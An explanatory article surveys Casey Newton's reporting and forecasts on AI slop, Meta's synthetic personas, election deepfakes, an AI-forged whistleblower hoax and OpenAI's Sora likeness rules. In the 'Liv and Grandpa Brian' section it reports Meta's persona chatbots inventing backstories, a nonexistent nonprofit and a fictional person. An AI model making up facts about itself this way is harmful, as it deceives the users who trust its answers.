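# Casey Newton on AI slop, Sora and synthetic media on social platforms

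## Who is Casey Newton, and what did Newton expect AI to do to Facebook and Instagram?

Casey Newton is a technology journalist in San Francisco who writes about social networks and the companies that build AI. He worked full time for Vox Media from 2013 to 2020 and was the longtime Silicon Valley editor of its technology site, The Verge. In October 2020 he founded Platformer, a newsletter on technology and democracy. According to his own biography, it has more than 200,000 readers a week, and his main subjects are content moderation, the governance of platforms and the labour practices of large technology companies. Much of this falls under what the industry calls trust and safety, the work of writing and enforcing a platform's rules against harm and abuse.

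Newton also co-hosts podcasts with Kevin Roose. They launched Hard Fork at the New York Times in the autumn of 2022, a few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and AI soon became the show's main subject. Newton (2026) said goodbye to the show in *What was Hard Fork?*, published in September on the eve of the last episode. Its successor, Machine Gods, launched in October 2026 as a twice-weekly show. NPR, the American public radio network, distributes it and sells its advertising. Flynn and Fischer (2026), in *Kevin Roose and Casey Newton partner with NPR*, reported that the two hosts own the new company equally and that Platformer remains a separate business. According to *Casey Newton and Kevin Roose Launch 'Machine Gods' AI Podcast With NPR* (2026), the first episode dealt partly with a "sloppelganger" that was taking sales from Roose's book on Amazon.

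The joke depends on the word "slop". AI slop is low-effort text, images, audio or video that people produce in bulk with AI, usually to get attention or money. Synthetic media is the wider term for any images, audio or video that AI has made or substantially altered, whether or not anyone intends them to deceive. It includes carefully made AI films, which few people would call slop.

Newton discloses in Platformer's *Ethics policy* that his partner, now his fiancé, started work in January 2025 as a software engineer at Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude. Anthropic competes with OpenAI, so Newton has had a conflict of interest since then when he writes about AI, including OpenAI's Sora video app. He writes that his partner found the job independently, gives him no confidential information and will not act as a source. The two share household expenses but otherwise keep separate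 finances, and Newton owns no individual stocks. He links to the disclosure at the top of any column that mainly concerns Anthropic, its competitors or the AI industry, which doesn't remove the conflict but lets readers take it into account. He worked out his expectations for Facebook and Instagram in columns from 2023 and 2024, before his partner started the job.

### The synthetic social network

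Newton set out the idea in September 2023, in Platformer's *The synthetic social network is coming*. Two announcements in one week prompted it. OpenAI gave ChatGPT a voice, and Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, unveiled 28 chatbots with personalities for its messaging apps. Celebrities including Snoop Dogg, Kendall Jenner and the YouTube star MrBeast voiced invented characters, such as MrBeast's teasing big brother, Zach.

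Newton's argument began with his experience of talking to ChatGPT. He found the app's prose dry, but it had a hint of personality when he spoke with it, and he could imagine later versions becoming companions that remember a user's life and never tire. He thought people with plenty of friends might find that cloying, but lonely or isolated people might not. He recalled a trans teenager who had told Hard Fork about getting daily affirmations from ChatGPT.

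Newton was much less impressed by Meta's characters. He thought anyone who wanted to talk to a synthetic MrBeast would want MrBeast, not the character Zach, and he struggled to see more than passing novelty in the rest. He guessed that celebrities were not yet ready to let Meta use their whole personas, and that the real product would come once they were.

Newton cared more about where Meta planned to put the characters. Until then, social apps had mostly used AI to rank posts, deciding which ones a user saw first. Now the characters had their own Facebook pages and Instagram accounts, and their messages would arrive in the same inbox as messages from friends and family. He supposed they would soon be making Reels, Instagram's short videos, and that a feed that had once connected people would then become "a partially synthetic social network". He thought it might feel personalised and entertaining,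 or "uncanny, hollow, and junky", and he expected opinions to differ.

Seven months later, Newton was bolder. Meta had released a new language model, Llama 3, and was putting an assistant built on it into apps with 3.19 billion daily users. In Platformer's *How Meta is paving the way for synthetic social networks*, Newton conceded that most of the 28 characters had gained little traction; the fake Snoop Dogg had barely 14,000 followers, compared with 86.7 million for the real one. But the New York Times had just reported that Meta would offer creators the product Newton had been waiting for, a chatbot trained on the way they speak that would answer fans in the creators' direct messages.

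He then divided Facebook's history into eras. The first was for talking with friends and family, and the second, influenced by TikTok, centered on creators and other strangers. In the next, people would regularly interact with bots as well as humans, and might not always know or care which was which. Newton thought synthetic chats and media were "about to become hugely popular", even though instinct might suggest that users would hate them. He pointed to Character.AI and Replika, where people chat with artificial characters and companions, and to "Shrimp Jesus", a series of AI-generated images on Facebook that combined Christ with crustaceans. Earlier in the column he had also cited Snapchat's chatbot, which by the company's count received 10 billion messages from 150 million users within two months.

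None of these examples shows people welcoming an AI account among their friends, which was the distinctive part of the forecast. Snapchat's users were asking a tool for recipes and restaurants, Replika's users went looking for an artificial companion, and Shrimp Jesus was a picture that turned up in a feed. The Shrimp Jesus example also looked weaker once researchers and reporters had worked out how such pictures spread.

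### Where the slop came from

In August 2024, DiResta and Goldstein showed in *How spammers and scammers leverage AI-generated images on Facebook for audience growth* that spammers and scammers were behind many of these images, apparently seeking profit or clout rather than pursuing an ideology. Facebook's feed sometimes recommended the unlabelled images to users who did not follow the pages and did not realise that AI had made them. This supports the "not knowing" half of Newton's phrase about not knowing or caring. It is much weaker evidence of demand for synthetic media, because people who like an image they take for a photograph are not showing that they want AI-generated ones.

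404 Media's *Where Facebook's AI Slop Comes From*, published the same month, found that Facebook itself was paying creators in India, Vietnam and the Philippines for bizarre AI spam, which they learned to make from YouTube influencers and guides sold on Telegram. According to Gizmodo's summary, creators post dozens of generated images a day across as many accounts as possible, and an account that posts consistently may be invited to join Facebook's Creator Bonus Program. Willison (2024), a software developer who keeps a weblog on AI, quoted a passage in which one of the YouTube instructors pauses on an image of a man being eaten by bugs, notes that it got 700 likes within two to four hours, and reckons that the picture alone must have earned $100. That figure is a salesman's guess rather than a payment record, but it explains why creators found the work attractive.

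By the summer of 2024, synthetic media had spread through Facebook, as Newton had expected. He had pictured Meta's bots posting it, but people did most of the posting, for small sums paid partly by Facebook's own programme.

Meta then moved to make such posts itself. At its developer conference in September 2024, it announced a test of images "imagined for you", which its AI would generate unprompted and place in Facebook and Instagram feeds. Some would draw on a user's interests and others would use the user's likeness. Axios' *Meta's new AI-made posts open a Pandora's box* reported that users could opt out, and cautioned that many people lose interest in AI content once the novelty fades, because so much of it is mediocre, impersonal and monotonous. 404 Media's *Instagram Begins Randomly Showing Users AI-Generated Images of Themselves* later described a man who found a slideshow of himself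 in an endless maze of mirrors while scrolling through Instagram. He had previously uploaded selfies to Meta's image generator. Other Reddit users refused to believe him until Meta confirmed to 404 Media that the images were real, though it disputed that they were an ad.

This went further than what Newton described in 2023, because his AI characters had accounts and names, and now no one was posting at all. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told investors in October 2024 that the company would add "a whole new category of content" that AI had generated, summarised or pulled together, Fortune (2024) reported. Writing about Zuckerberg's plans, 404 Media objected that such networks were "not even remotely social".

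### Liv and Grandpa Brian

The clearest test of the forecast came in late December 2024, when Connor Hayes, Meta's vice-president of product for generative AI, told the Financial Times that the company expected AIs to exist on its platforms "kind of in the same way that accounts do". They would have biographies and profile pictures, and share their own posts. (Nieman Lab's *What We're Reading* (2025) credits the article to Cristina Criddle and Hannah Murphy.) These were AI personas, almost exactly as Newton had described them fifteen months before.

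Users searched for such personas and found some. The profile for "Liv" described a proud Black queer mother of two. It included watermarked AI pictures of children at the beach and a label disclosing that Meta managed the account. When the Washington Post columnist Karen Attiah asked who had made it, the chatbot answered that its creators were ten white men, one white woman and one Asian man. Ma (2025), in *Meta AI accounts turn on the company that created them*, adds that the same account had claimed to be Italian American in a chat with a white friend of Attiah's. Morrow (2025), in *Meta scrambles to delete its own AI accounts after backlash intensifies*, questioned "Grandpa Brian", supposedly a retired African-American entrepreneur born in Harlem in 1938. The chatbot cited a nonprofit and a real-life Brian, neither of which existed. When questioned further, it compared its own grandfatherly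 warmth to the tactics of cult leaders.

Lines like that one made headlines, but they are poor evidence about Meta, because a chatbot produces text that fits the conversation and the journalists had introduced the theme in their questions. Morrow acknowledged that Brian was hardly a reliable narrator. The exchanges do show that Meta had given its characters ethnic and sexual identities and that the characters then made up stories about where those identities came from, which is a narrower finding but still bad for the company.

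Meta began deleting the accounts on 3 January 2025. Its spokesperson, Liz Sweeney, told CNN that the Financial Times article was about a long-term vision, not a new product. She said the accounts came from an early experiment and that Meta was removing them because a bug kept people from blocking them.

404 Media's *Meta's AI Profiles Are Indistinguishable From Terrible Spam That Took Over Facebook* supports Meta's account of at least the profiles' age. It found that they had been up for well over a year and that users had almost universally ignored them. Meta had already deleted many, and the rest had posted nothing since April 2024, the month in which Newton wrote that synthetic media was about to become hugely popular. In a passage that Willison (2025) quoted, the article described the characters as bland and at times offensive, and said that people had "wholly rejected them".

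The Liv and Brian episode showed that Newton had read Meta's intentions correctly and early, and that he was right in 2023 to doubt that the characters would offer more than novelty. It counted against his 2024 prediction that users would take to AI companions on a social network as they had on Character.AI. One failed batch of characters does not settle the question, since he had always expected bots of real celebrities to do better than invented ones. But the accounts that came closest to his original description failed because hardly anyone wanted them, and people got angry only when they noticed that the accounts existed.

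In October 2025, Zuckerberg told investors on Meta's *Third Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025) that social media had gone through two eras. The first consisted of posts from friends, family and accounts that people followed directly, and the second added creators' material. Now that AI made it easier to create and remix content, Meta would add "yet another huge corpus of content on top of those". His prepared remarks did not use the words "third era", but they implied one. His account was very close to the one Newton had given eighteen months earlier, except that Newton's third era was about whom people would talk to, while Zuckerberg's was about giving Meta's recommendation systems far more posts to choose from and did not include bots with names and profiles. Judging by the previous two years, Zuckerberg's version better described what was happening to the feeds. It was also a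 plan presented to shareholders, and there was little evidence of what users wanted. Meta reported that Vibes, its new feed of AI-made video, was growing quickly and that people had made more than 20 billion images with its tools, but making images for themselves does not show that people want to see images made by strangers.

### Ed Zitron's complaint

Ed Zitron, who writes the newsletter Where's Your Ed At, thinks Newton should have been angrier about all this, and sooner. In *The Slop Society*, published in January 2025, Zitron argued that Meta had spent years making Facebook and Instagram worse to pursue growth, that slop was the latest stage of the decline, and that sympathetic journalists had given the company cover. Newton was his main example. Zitron says Newton regularly ignored the poor quality of Meta's core products while promoting its AI and its promises about the future. He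 calls Newton's September 2024 column on Zuckerberg's conference speech "stenography for the powerful". He also cites a 2021 interview about the metaverse and another 2021 piece that, in his view, tried to undercut the whistleblower Frances Haugen. He does not allege that Newton invented anything or took money, and he declines to guess at Newton's motives.

As one piece of evidence, Zitron quotes Newton as writing in 2023 that the move from feeds of friends to Meta's "algorithmic wonderland" was going "mostly without incident". The quotation is accurate but leaves out the second half of the sentence. In Platformer's *Meta's Nick Clegg on how AI is reshaping the feed*, Newton went on to say that the change had given Meta a new policy problem, and he warned in the next paragraph that a company that does not understand its own recommendations can end up promoting all sorts of harms. He also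 called the new feed jarring, suggested that the outcry had faded partly because changes like this wear people down, and noted that Meta's published explanations of its ranking systems showed how it works to keep people in its apps. Zitron uses the term "puff piece" for Newton's interviews with executives such as Clegg, which is too strong for this column. Still, Newton also wrote that the recommendations really were better than a year before, and he offered little support for this beyond his own scrolling.

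The claim that Newton pumped up Meta's AI is weaker. In the two columns on synthetic social networks, he dismissed the celebrity bots and wrote that he had seen Llama 3 do almost nothing that ChatGPT wasn't already doing in 2022. But Zitron does not mention a passage in those columns that may be the best support for his broader point. By April 2024, Shrimp Jesus was a plain sign that something had gone wrong with Facebook's feed, but Newton brought it up in passing as a sign of what people wanted.

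Zitron himself provides much of the evidence in Newton's defence. He praises Newton's work on the lives of Facebook's moderators, on the takeover of Twitter and, that same month, on Meta's new speech rules, where Newton had revealed internal guidelines that allowed users to call trans people mentally ill. One Platformer column from those weeks was headlined "Meta surrenders to the right on speech", and according to the summary of another, Meta had built effective systems to reduce the reach of fake news and had just shut them down. Zitron replies that this criticism of Meta came late. That is fair for Newton's coverage of product quality but harder to sustain for moderation, which he had reported on critically since his years at The Verge.

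Newton does not appear to have answered Zitron's essay in public. The closest thing to a defence is an interview he gave Longform years earlier, while he was still at The Verge. He recalled a Facebook employee telling him that critical articles helped people inside the company argue for changes. Newton said that if the platforms were going to be around anyway, people should want them to get better. Zitron starts from the opposite view, that Meta makes its products worse on purpose because doing so is profitable. He also predicted that Meta's revenue would rise briefly and that it would then steadily lose users, which would take a few quarters to show. Three quarters later, Meta reported that daily use was still growing across Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp.

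## How much harm did Newton expect from election deepfakes and other fakes meant to deceive?

In January 2024, Newton was worried about election deepfakes but hopeful on balance. A deepfake is synthetic media that realistically shows a real person saying or doing something they did not. Elections affecting about half the world's population were due that year, and OpenAI (2024) published its policies for them on 15 January. Newton used the announcement to assess the situation in Platformer's *OpenAI makes an election plan* (2024).

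Newton's worries began with Slovakia's 2023 election. Before the vote, a synthetic recording circulated in which the liberal opposition leader, Michal Šimečka, seemed to plan to buy votes and rig the result. It spread during a moratorium on media coverage of the election. Šimečka led in the exit polls but lost. Newton, who took the case from a Financial Times article by Hannah Murphy, noted that no one had identified the culprits and that the recording's influence was hard to determine. People answer exit polls after voting, so the gap between the polls and the result cannot show that the recording changed anyone's mind.

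Newton was also "shaken" by news of a network of 30 YouTube channels that used AI voices to read out pro-China and anti-American essays. It had 730,000 subscribers and nearly 120 million views, and YouTube had closed only some of the accounts. This looked like an influence campaign, a coordinated and usually covert effort to sway public opinion. Newton thought the platforms were getting worse at catching such campaigns. Some had laid off many of the people who worked on election integrity, and X had promised to moderate as little as possible. The US government had stopped sharing information with platforms while the Supreme Court considered whether official pressure on them violated the First Amendment.

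The most useful example came from Britain, where the Guardian reported that deepfake videos of Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, had reached as many as 400,000 views on Facebook before Meta removed them. In one, a fake BBC newsreader announced a scandal about Sunak's secret earnings. Newton wrote that the case tested two of his assumptions. He had expected heads of state to withstand deepfakes better than lesser-known candidates, because the national media would spend more time debunking fakes about them. He had also expected platforms to remove fakes of national figures quickly, for fear of government reprisals. Meta said it had removed most of the videos before the Guardian published its story, but Newton thought hundreds of thousands of views were too many.

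His hope came partly from OpenAI's rules. The company banned chatbots that impersonate real people or institutions, and applications that discourage voting or misstate how to vote. It also barred developers from building tools for political campaigning and lobbying until it knew more about how persuasive its models were. Newton liked that OpenAI had acted before a disaster, probably giving up millions in revenue. But he expected smaller startups and open-source projects to release more permissive tools.

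Newton's other source of hope was state law. He cited David W. Chen's reporting in the New York Times that only California and Texas had laws on AI in campaign advertising at the start of 2023. Washington, Minnesota and Michigan had since passed laws with strong bipartisan support requiring campaign ads to disclose the use of AI, and 11 more states had introduced similar bills by early January. Newton thought legislators had moved quickly partly out of self-interest. One in Kentucky, for example, feared a last-minute deepfake about an illicit relationship with a pet sheep. Newton thought such laws should help most in state and local races, which get less press coverage.

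A month earlier, in Platformer's *14 predictions about 2024* (2023), Newton had predicted more firmly that the US presidential election would be full of synthetic media and that it mostly wouldn't matter. This was because he thought the media would check fake videos of the candidates in real time and most platforms would restrict their reach.

### Dirty tricks and jokes

By May, Newton still found it hard to imagine platform policies deciding the presidential race, but he expected a flood of fakes "any week now" and thought synthetic media aimed at local, state and national races was all but guaranteed. Platformer's *Inside OpenAI’s new plan for fighting deepfakes* (2024) examines C2PA, a standard that attaches a tamper-proof record of a file's origins to the file. Newton pointed out that most uploads would not carry the record and that anyone could remove it by taking a screenshot. In April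 he had cited Shrimp Jesus as a sign of what people enjoyed, but he now attributed most such images to the standard spam practice of building an audience with clickbait and then selling it low-quality goods.

That summer, Newton became preoccupied with a different kind of fake. In July, Elon Musk, who owns X, shared a version of a Kamala Harris campaign ad in which a cloned voice called President Biden senile and Harris a "diversity hire". The first account to post it on X had marked it as parody, but Musk left the label off, and his post had 98 million views when the New York Times wrote about it. Around the same time, X filled with jokes based on a false claim that J.D. Vance, Donald Trump's running mate, had described having sex with a couch in his memoir. Someone had made the story up and added a fake page reference, without needing AI.

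Newton discussed the Harris clip and the couch story together in Platformer's *Welcome to the shitpost election* (2024). To shitpost is to derail an online discussion with fake, outrageous and often low-quality material. Earlier campaign lies, such as the claim that Barack Obama was born abroad, were dirty tricks meant to be believed, and the people behind them tried to hide their role in spreading them. The clip and the story were openly shared as "jokes". Newton considered both obviously untrue, but he thought the people sharing them would be happy for others to believe them. He compared them to bullshit as the philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined it, speech meant to persuade without regard for the truth.

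Fakes meant to deceive and fakes meant as jokes call for different remedies. A fact-check or a label can defeat a fake that works only if people believe it, such as the Slovak recording. It does little against a joke, since the people sharing it mostly know that it is false and enjoy it anyway. Indicator's *Faked Up 11* judged the Harris clip "more meme than misinformation" and doubted that a warning label would have helped anyone who believed it. In Connecticut Public's *How AI-generated memes are changing the 2024 election* (2024), the political scientist Brendan Nyhan said that such AI images remind supporters which side they are on.

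But Newton separated jokes from deception too sharply. He called the couch story self-evidently false after quoting a writer for The Cut who observed that many people had believed it without question. People can also share a joke without its label, as Musk did when he reposted the Harris clip.

The July column was gloomier than the one in January, although the fakes were sillier. Newton now worried less that voters would be fooled than that they no longer cared. He thought Americans had become used to manipulation, that platforms had cut the staff who might have resisted it, and that people seemed "perfectly content with fiction" for the moment. He still expected more harmful fakes to follow.

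Two of his other Platformer headlines were more reassuring. The summary of *Election deepfakes make a shallow impact* was that politicians were so far using generative AI "in mostly conventional ways". The summary of *How influence campaigns stopped working* was that social networks had proved less susceptible to attacks like those of 2016, when Russian operatives flooded them with fake accounts, and that no one likes AI slop.

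OpenAI's monitoring supports that view of influence campaigns. The Record reported in 2024 that none of the operations OpenAI had caught using its tools scored above 2 out of 6 on the Breakout Scale, which measures how far a campaign spreads beyond its own accounts. Meta had reached a similar conclusion about its platforms. By October, OpenAI had disrupted more than 20 operations that year, according to its report *An update on disrupting deceptive uses of AI* (2024), though it can count only the ones it detects.

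### Did the deepfakes matter?

In Platformer's *15 predictions for 2025* (December 2024), Newton marked his forecast about synthetic media in the election as "Right" and gave no explanation.

The best-known count of cases largely supports his view. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, examined all 78 uses of AI that Wired magazine had recorded in elections around the world in 2024. *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, reports that 39 involved no intent to deceive. These included parodies, translated speeches and a Californian candidate's use of a clone of his own voice when he had laryngitis. For each of the 39 deceptive cases, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated what a similar fake would have cost without AI, for example by hiring a voice actor or video editor. No estimate exceeded a few hundred dollars. They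 also cite the News Literacy Project, which found that "cheap fakes", made by ordinary editing or by mislabelling real footage, were seven times as common as AI-generated content in the misinformation it documented about the US election.

Kapoor and Narayanan had predicted before the elections that AI would not cause a misinformation crisis, so they, like Newton, were checking their own forecast. They acknowledge that the database may have many gaps. But researchers at Purdue University, using a separate collection, also found that most political deepfakes were not intended to mislead, according to Tech Policy Press' *Scrutinizing the Many Faces of Political Deepfakes*.

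It is harder to say how many votes the deceptive fakes changed, because counts of incidents don't measure persuasion. Public Knowledge's *So Far, the Biggest Threat to Election Integrity in 2024 Isn’t Deepfakes* (2024) cites an Alan Turing Institute study that found no real effect on the results of elections held earlier that year. The study also noted that the people spreading viral fakes tended to agree with them already. *Don’t Panic Yet*, a review of the 2023–2024 elections, concluded that other factors, including politicians' own willingness to lie, largely overshadowed AI. On this evidence, Newton's forecast was sound for national elections.

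His reasons for it were weaker. He had counted on most platforms to restrict the reach of fakes, but Frances-Wright and Meyer (2024), in *Platforms fail to label and remove AI-generated and manipulated election content*, found that they often did not. They searched Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, X and TikTok for 12 fakes already debunked by the press, and easily found 154 posts that the platforms had neither removed nor properly labelled. Those posts had 51 million impressions, not counting Facebook and Instagram, which gave no figures. A video with voice-cloned audio of Biden swearing after he left the race had over 28 million views on X alone. Some commenters still believed a fake article about Tim Walz, Harris's running mate, more than three weeks after it was debunked.

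Frances-Wright and Meyer were looking for failures, so their total cannot show what share of fakes the platforms caught, and impressions don't show how many people believed the fakes. Their findings still count against Newton's assumption that platforms would move quickly to protect national figures. Musk's post of the Harris clip is stronger evidence against it, because the platform's owner was spreading the fake himself.

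The companies that make image generators were no more consistent. Greene, Norton and Shapiro (2025), in *Evaluating Text-to-Image Platforms’ Content Moderation During the 2024 US Presidential Election*, turned 200 headlines about eight American politicians into 400 requests for photographs. They sent all 400 to three services every week from 4 August to 30 November 2024, for a total of 7,200 requests per service.

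| Service | Requests blocked | How it handled politicians |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (DALL·E 3) | 17.0% | Rewrote requests to take out names; about 1% still had a politician's name afterwards |
| Stability AI | 14.8% | Blocked almost nothing until late October, then about 64% of requests |
| StarryAI | 0% | Neither blocked nor rewrote anything |

OpenAI's low blocking rate is misleading because a request for a picture of Tim Walz campaigning became one for an unnamed male politician, which made the service of little use for deepfakes. That fits Newton's praise for the company in January, and StarryAI's results fit his warning that others would be more permissive. Stability AI's change came two weeks before the vote, without a clear change in its stated policy. In that period it blocked 96% of requests about people on the presidential tickets and 31.5% of those about the other politicians. The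 test measured only refusals, so it cannot show how many people made such images or whether any voter believed one.

Newton's other assumption, that lesser-known candidates are more vulnerable, remains largely untested. Nearly all the prominent American cases involved presidents, presidential candidates or their running mates. A fake aimed at a state legislator might do more damage without ever being recorded in a national database.

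### Elections after 2024

The newer evidence mostly points towards open use of AI rather than deception. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) found that deception was neither the main motive for using AI nor its main effect. It drew on interviews with fact-checkers, journalists and officials in Taiwan and India, and with Indian influencers and political consultants. The Indian creators wanted to persuade, and they often made their use of AI obvious to reduce their legal and reputational risks. Andrew Cuomo used AI-generated video of himself in an ad during his 2025 campaign for mayor of New York. Columbia Journalism Review's *Cuomo Deepfaked Himself. You Can Too* (2025) grouped the ad with videos from the same week in which Trump mocked Democratic leaders and California's governor, Gavin Newsom, mocked Vance.

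The same article reported that AI companies were quietly abandoning the limits on images and video of public figures that Google and OpenAI had enforced in 2024. This weakens one of Newton's reasons for hope, because he had wanted other developers to copy OpenAI's caution, but OpenAI was now relaxing it.

AI can also do harm without a convincing fake, because once people know it can fabricate video, they can dismiss real video as fabricated. Researchers call this the liar's dividend. Newton did not raise it in his January 2024 column. By that August, Trump was falsely claiming that AI had inflated the crowds at Harris's rallies, and the Integrity Institute's *Don’t Let Generative AI Distract Us from the Real Election Risks* (2024) suggested that such accusations might matter more than actual uses of AI. The American Prospect's *American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes* (2026) gives a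 more serious example from Minneapolis. Alex Pretti had a confrontation with immigration officers days before his fatal encounter with them, and people dismissed authentic videos of the confrontation as fake.

It has also become harder to know whether influence campaigns are still failing. In September 2026, after X took down a network of Chinese bots, DiResta's *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again* described how the United States had dismantled much of its capacity to study such operations. She has a stake in this because she helped run the Election Integrity Partnership, one of the projects under attack. But if fewer people are looking for these campaigns, a lack of discoveries is less reassuring than it was in 2024.

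Newton had largely stopped focusing on election deepfakes by the time Platformer published *11 predictions for 2026* (2025). None of his forecasts there concerned them, and his one forecast about the midterms was that AI would not be a dominant issue. A few weeks later, someone tried to deceive him personally.

### The whistleblower who wasn't

Over the first weekend of January 2026, a Reddit user who claimed to be a software engineer about to quit alleged fraud at an unnamed food delivery app. The user wrote that the app gave drivers a "desperation score" and stopped showing high-paying orders to those who accepted any order. The post got 86,000 upvotes, and a screenshot of it drew more than 36 million views on X. Newton, eager for a scoop, messaged the author. He tells the story in Platformer's *Debunking the AI food delivery hoax that fooled Reddit*.

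The supposed whistleblower replied nine minutes later on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. When Newton asked for proof of identity, they sent a photo of an Uber Eats employee badge with the name blurred out. The next morning they sent an 18-page paper, marked "Confidential" on every page and supposedly written by a behavioural economics group at Uber. The paper was full of charts and formulas and described the system behind the desperation score. It also supported every other claim in the post, including ones that didn't belong in a technical paper, and ended by proposing to use drivers' Apple Watch data and to listen through their phones for crying or arguments.

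Newton admits that the document fooled him at first. It resembled AI papers he had read and perhaps half understood, and he wanted it to be true. His doubts grew when the source pressed him about when he would publish, mentioned other reporters who had the document, and could not name a colleague who might explain it.

He then uploaded the badge to Google's Gemini, which can detect SynthID, an invisible watermark that Google embeds in images its AI makes. According to Gemini, Google's AI had generated or edited most or all of the picture. Newton asked for a name and a LinkedIn profile. "Thats ok. Bye," the source wrote, and deleted the Signal account a few hours later. A former engineer at a ridesharing company went through the paper for Newton and pointed out mistakes. The engineer explained that companies do not put in writing sinister plans for exploiting workers and evading regulators.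 Uber Eats and DoorDash both denied that the post was about them or that they did what it described.

The watermark gave Newton a quick answer only because the hoaxer had used Google's tool, and it exposed only the badge, not the document. The rest took ordinary reporting, which meant asking for a second source and finding someone who understood the subject. But some news outlets had lent the allegations credibility before several journalists exposed the evidence as AI-generated, Jones (2026) reported in *AI-generated Reddit post shows challenges in detecting fact from fiction*.

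Newton's main conclusion was that AI had made fake evidence much faster to produce than to check. AI could generate the paper in minutes and the badge in seconds, while checking them still took hours. For most of his career, an 18-page technical document would have seemed credible largely because few people would have spent so long making one to trick a reporter. Alexios Mantzarlis, who co-writes Indicator, told him that hoaxers could now bog down reporters with plausible evidence on a scale that was not possible before, taking time away from real leads.

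This is a better argument for worrying about AI fakes than most arguments about elections. Kapoor and Narayanan were probably right that making fakes easier to produce changes little when the hard part is reaching and persuading voters. The Reddit post had already reached millions without the badge or the paper. But those forgeries were meant only to convince a reporter who treated effort as a sign of honesty, so it mattered a great deal that they had become easier to make. Newton did not expect the experience to protect him next time, and he wrote that he was becoming more worried given how quickly AI was improving.

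## What did Newton find in Sora, and how did Newton judge its rules on likeness?

On 30 September 2025, three months before the fake whistleblower contacted Newton, OpenAI released Sora, an iPhone app for making and sharing ten-second AI videos, to invited users in the United States and Canada. Newton got access that morning, spent the day making fake videos of himself, and published his account that same day in Platformer's *OpenAI launches a social network*.

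Sora closely resembled TikTok, and TikTok, Reels and YouTube Shorts were already filling up with AI video. Newton saw the cameo as the new part. A cameo was a digital copy of a user's face and voice that the app could put into any scene someone described. This let people use another person's likeness (their recognisable face, body or voice) in their own videos.

To record a cameo, the user said three numbers and looked at the camera, then left, right, up and down, according to 404 Media's *OpenAI’s Sora 2 Copyright Infringement Machine Features Nazi SpongeBobs and Criminal Pikachus*. Newton thought the copy of his face and body was surprisingly good. The voice only occasionally sounded like him, but he had expected worse from so few words.

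The user then decided who could use the cameo. PJ Vogt, who interviewed Newton two days after the launch for Search Engine's *Cocomelon For Adults* (2025), described the choices as yourself, your friends or strangers. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had opened his cameo to everyone, and he soon appeared throughout the feed. An OpenAI employee boasted that his fake security footage of Altman stealing computer chips from a shop was the most liked video on Sora.

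To make a video, the user typed a description and waited a few minutes for a notification. Newton made videos of himself walking through San Francisco with a bulldog and recording a podcast with a microphone that became sentient. He could share the results with followers, send them privately to friends in the app, or download them with a Sora watermark. Users could also remix a video in the feed by typing a change, and the new version appeared beside the original. Newton saw people remix a clip of a meme character in a video game by moving him to another game or replacing him with Jesus.

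Newton made another video partly to test Sora's limits on copyright. He asked Sora to trap him in the original Mortal Kombat arcade game, and it readily showed him losing to Raiden, a character who throws lightning, with his health bar labelled "Casey". OpenAI evidently allowed the use of a famous commercial game, but one video is little evidence of where its limits lay.

Newton and his friends enjoyed all this. He began the column with Hollywood actors' anger at Tilly Norwood, an AI "actor" whose makers were looking for an agent. He thought both sides had a point, because AI could replace performers cheaply but could also allow strange new kinds of creativity. Testing Sora also led him to ask, more broadly, what happens when most of the video people watch is synthetic and personalised to their own faces and voices as well as their tastes. In the synthetic social network he had imagined in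 2023, the artificial characters in the feed were other "people", but Sora could make the viewer one of the characters too.

He didn't try to answer the question that day, but he told Vogt he was confident cameos were "here to stay" because people would enjoy them in group chats. He also said that building a whole social network around them would be much harder. OpenAI later renamed cameos "characters" and closed Sora in April 2026.

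### Four disputes in a month

The trouble began with copyrighted characters, which OpenAI let people use at launch unless the owner had opted out. Within moments of opening the app, 404 Media's reporter was watching Pikachu rob a pharmacy and SpongeBob give a speech as Hitler. Field (2025) reported in *OpenAI wasn’t expecting Sora’s copyright drama* that Altman reversed the policy within days and said that OpenAI would "let rightsholders decide how to proceed". The new filters were so blunt that, eight days after the launch, users were complaining that they could hardly generate anything without getting a violation error, according to 404 Media's *People Are Crashing Out Over Sora 2’s New Guardrails*.

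OpenAI's rule was even looser for the dead. Users could depict historical figures without anyone's permission, and many made videos of Martin Luther King Jr., some silly and some racist. King's estate complained, and in mid-October OpenAI stopped users from depicting him. The families of other dead celebrities had also objected to vulgar or incriminating videos, according to NPR's *OpenAI blocks MLK Jr. videos on Sora after 'disrespectful depictions'* (2025). OpenAI then said that representatives could ask it to exclude a dead public figure.

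Bloomberg's *OpenAI Halts Depictions of MLK After ‘Disrespectful’ Videos* (2025) quotes OpenAI's explanation that there were "strong free speech interests" in depicting historical figures, but that public figures and their families should ultimately control their likeness. OpenAI had launched Sora on the first principle and was now adopting the second, but only for families who asked.

Bryan Cranston's case was different because OpenAI's rule for living people had been opt-in from the start. Users made videos of the actor even though he had never recorded a cameo or given permission. He alerted his union, SAG-AFTRA, and on 20 October OpenAI issued a joint statement with Cranston, the union and talent agencies. MacRumors' *OpenAI Strengthens Sora Protections Following Celebrity Deepfake Concerns* reported that the company had strengthened its guardrails against copying a voice or likeness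 without consent and promised to respond quickly to complaints. The same day, MPR News (2025) reported that OpenAI would block well-known characters from its public feed and take down existing videos that broke the rules.

This case also counts against an early defence of the app. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, had said in *Sora and the Big Bright Screen Slop Machine* that OpenAI was by all reports doing a good job of keeping real people out of videos they hadn't consented to, and was if anything too cautious. The rule was cautious, but the software enforcing it was less reliable than those reports suggested.

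Katie Notopoulos, a journalist, opened her Sora cameo to everyone, then found that a stranger had used it in a fetish video, one of many similar videos of women on the same profile. No consent rule could have prevented this, since she had consented. Willison (2025), in *Sora might have a 'pervert' problem on its hands*, thought the problem was probably intractable, because fetishes are so varied that it is hard to imagine software recognising them all. He credited Sora with making people opt in before strangers could use their faces. But someone who agrees to appear in strangers' videos can't foresee what the videos will be.

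The safeguards in OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026) partly address this. They date from March, a month before the app closed. People could see every video that used their character, including other users' unpublished drafts, and could delete videos or withdraw access at any time. They could also turn on stricter settings that limited major changes to their appearance and kept them out of embarrassing situations. People still had to do much of the work of protecting their likeness themselves.

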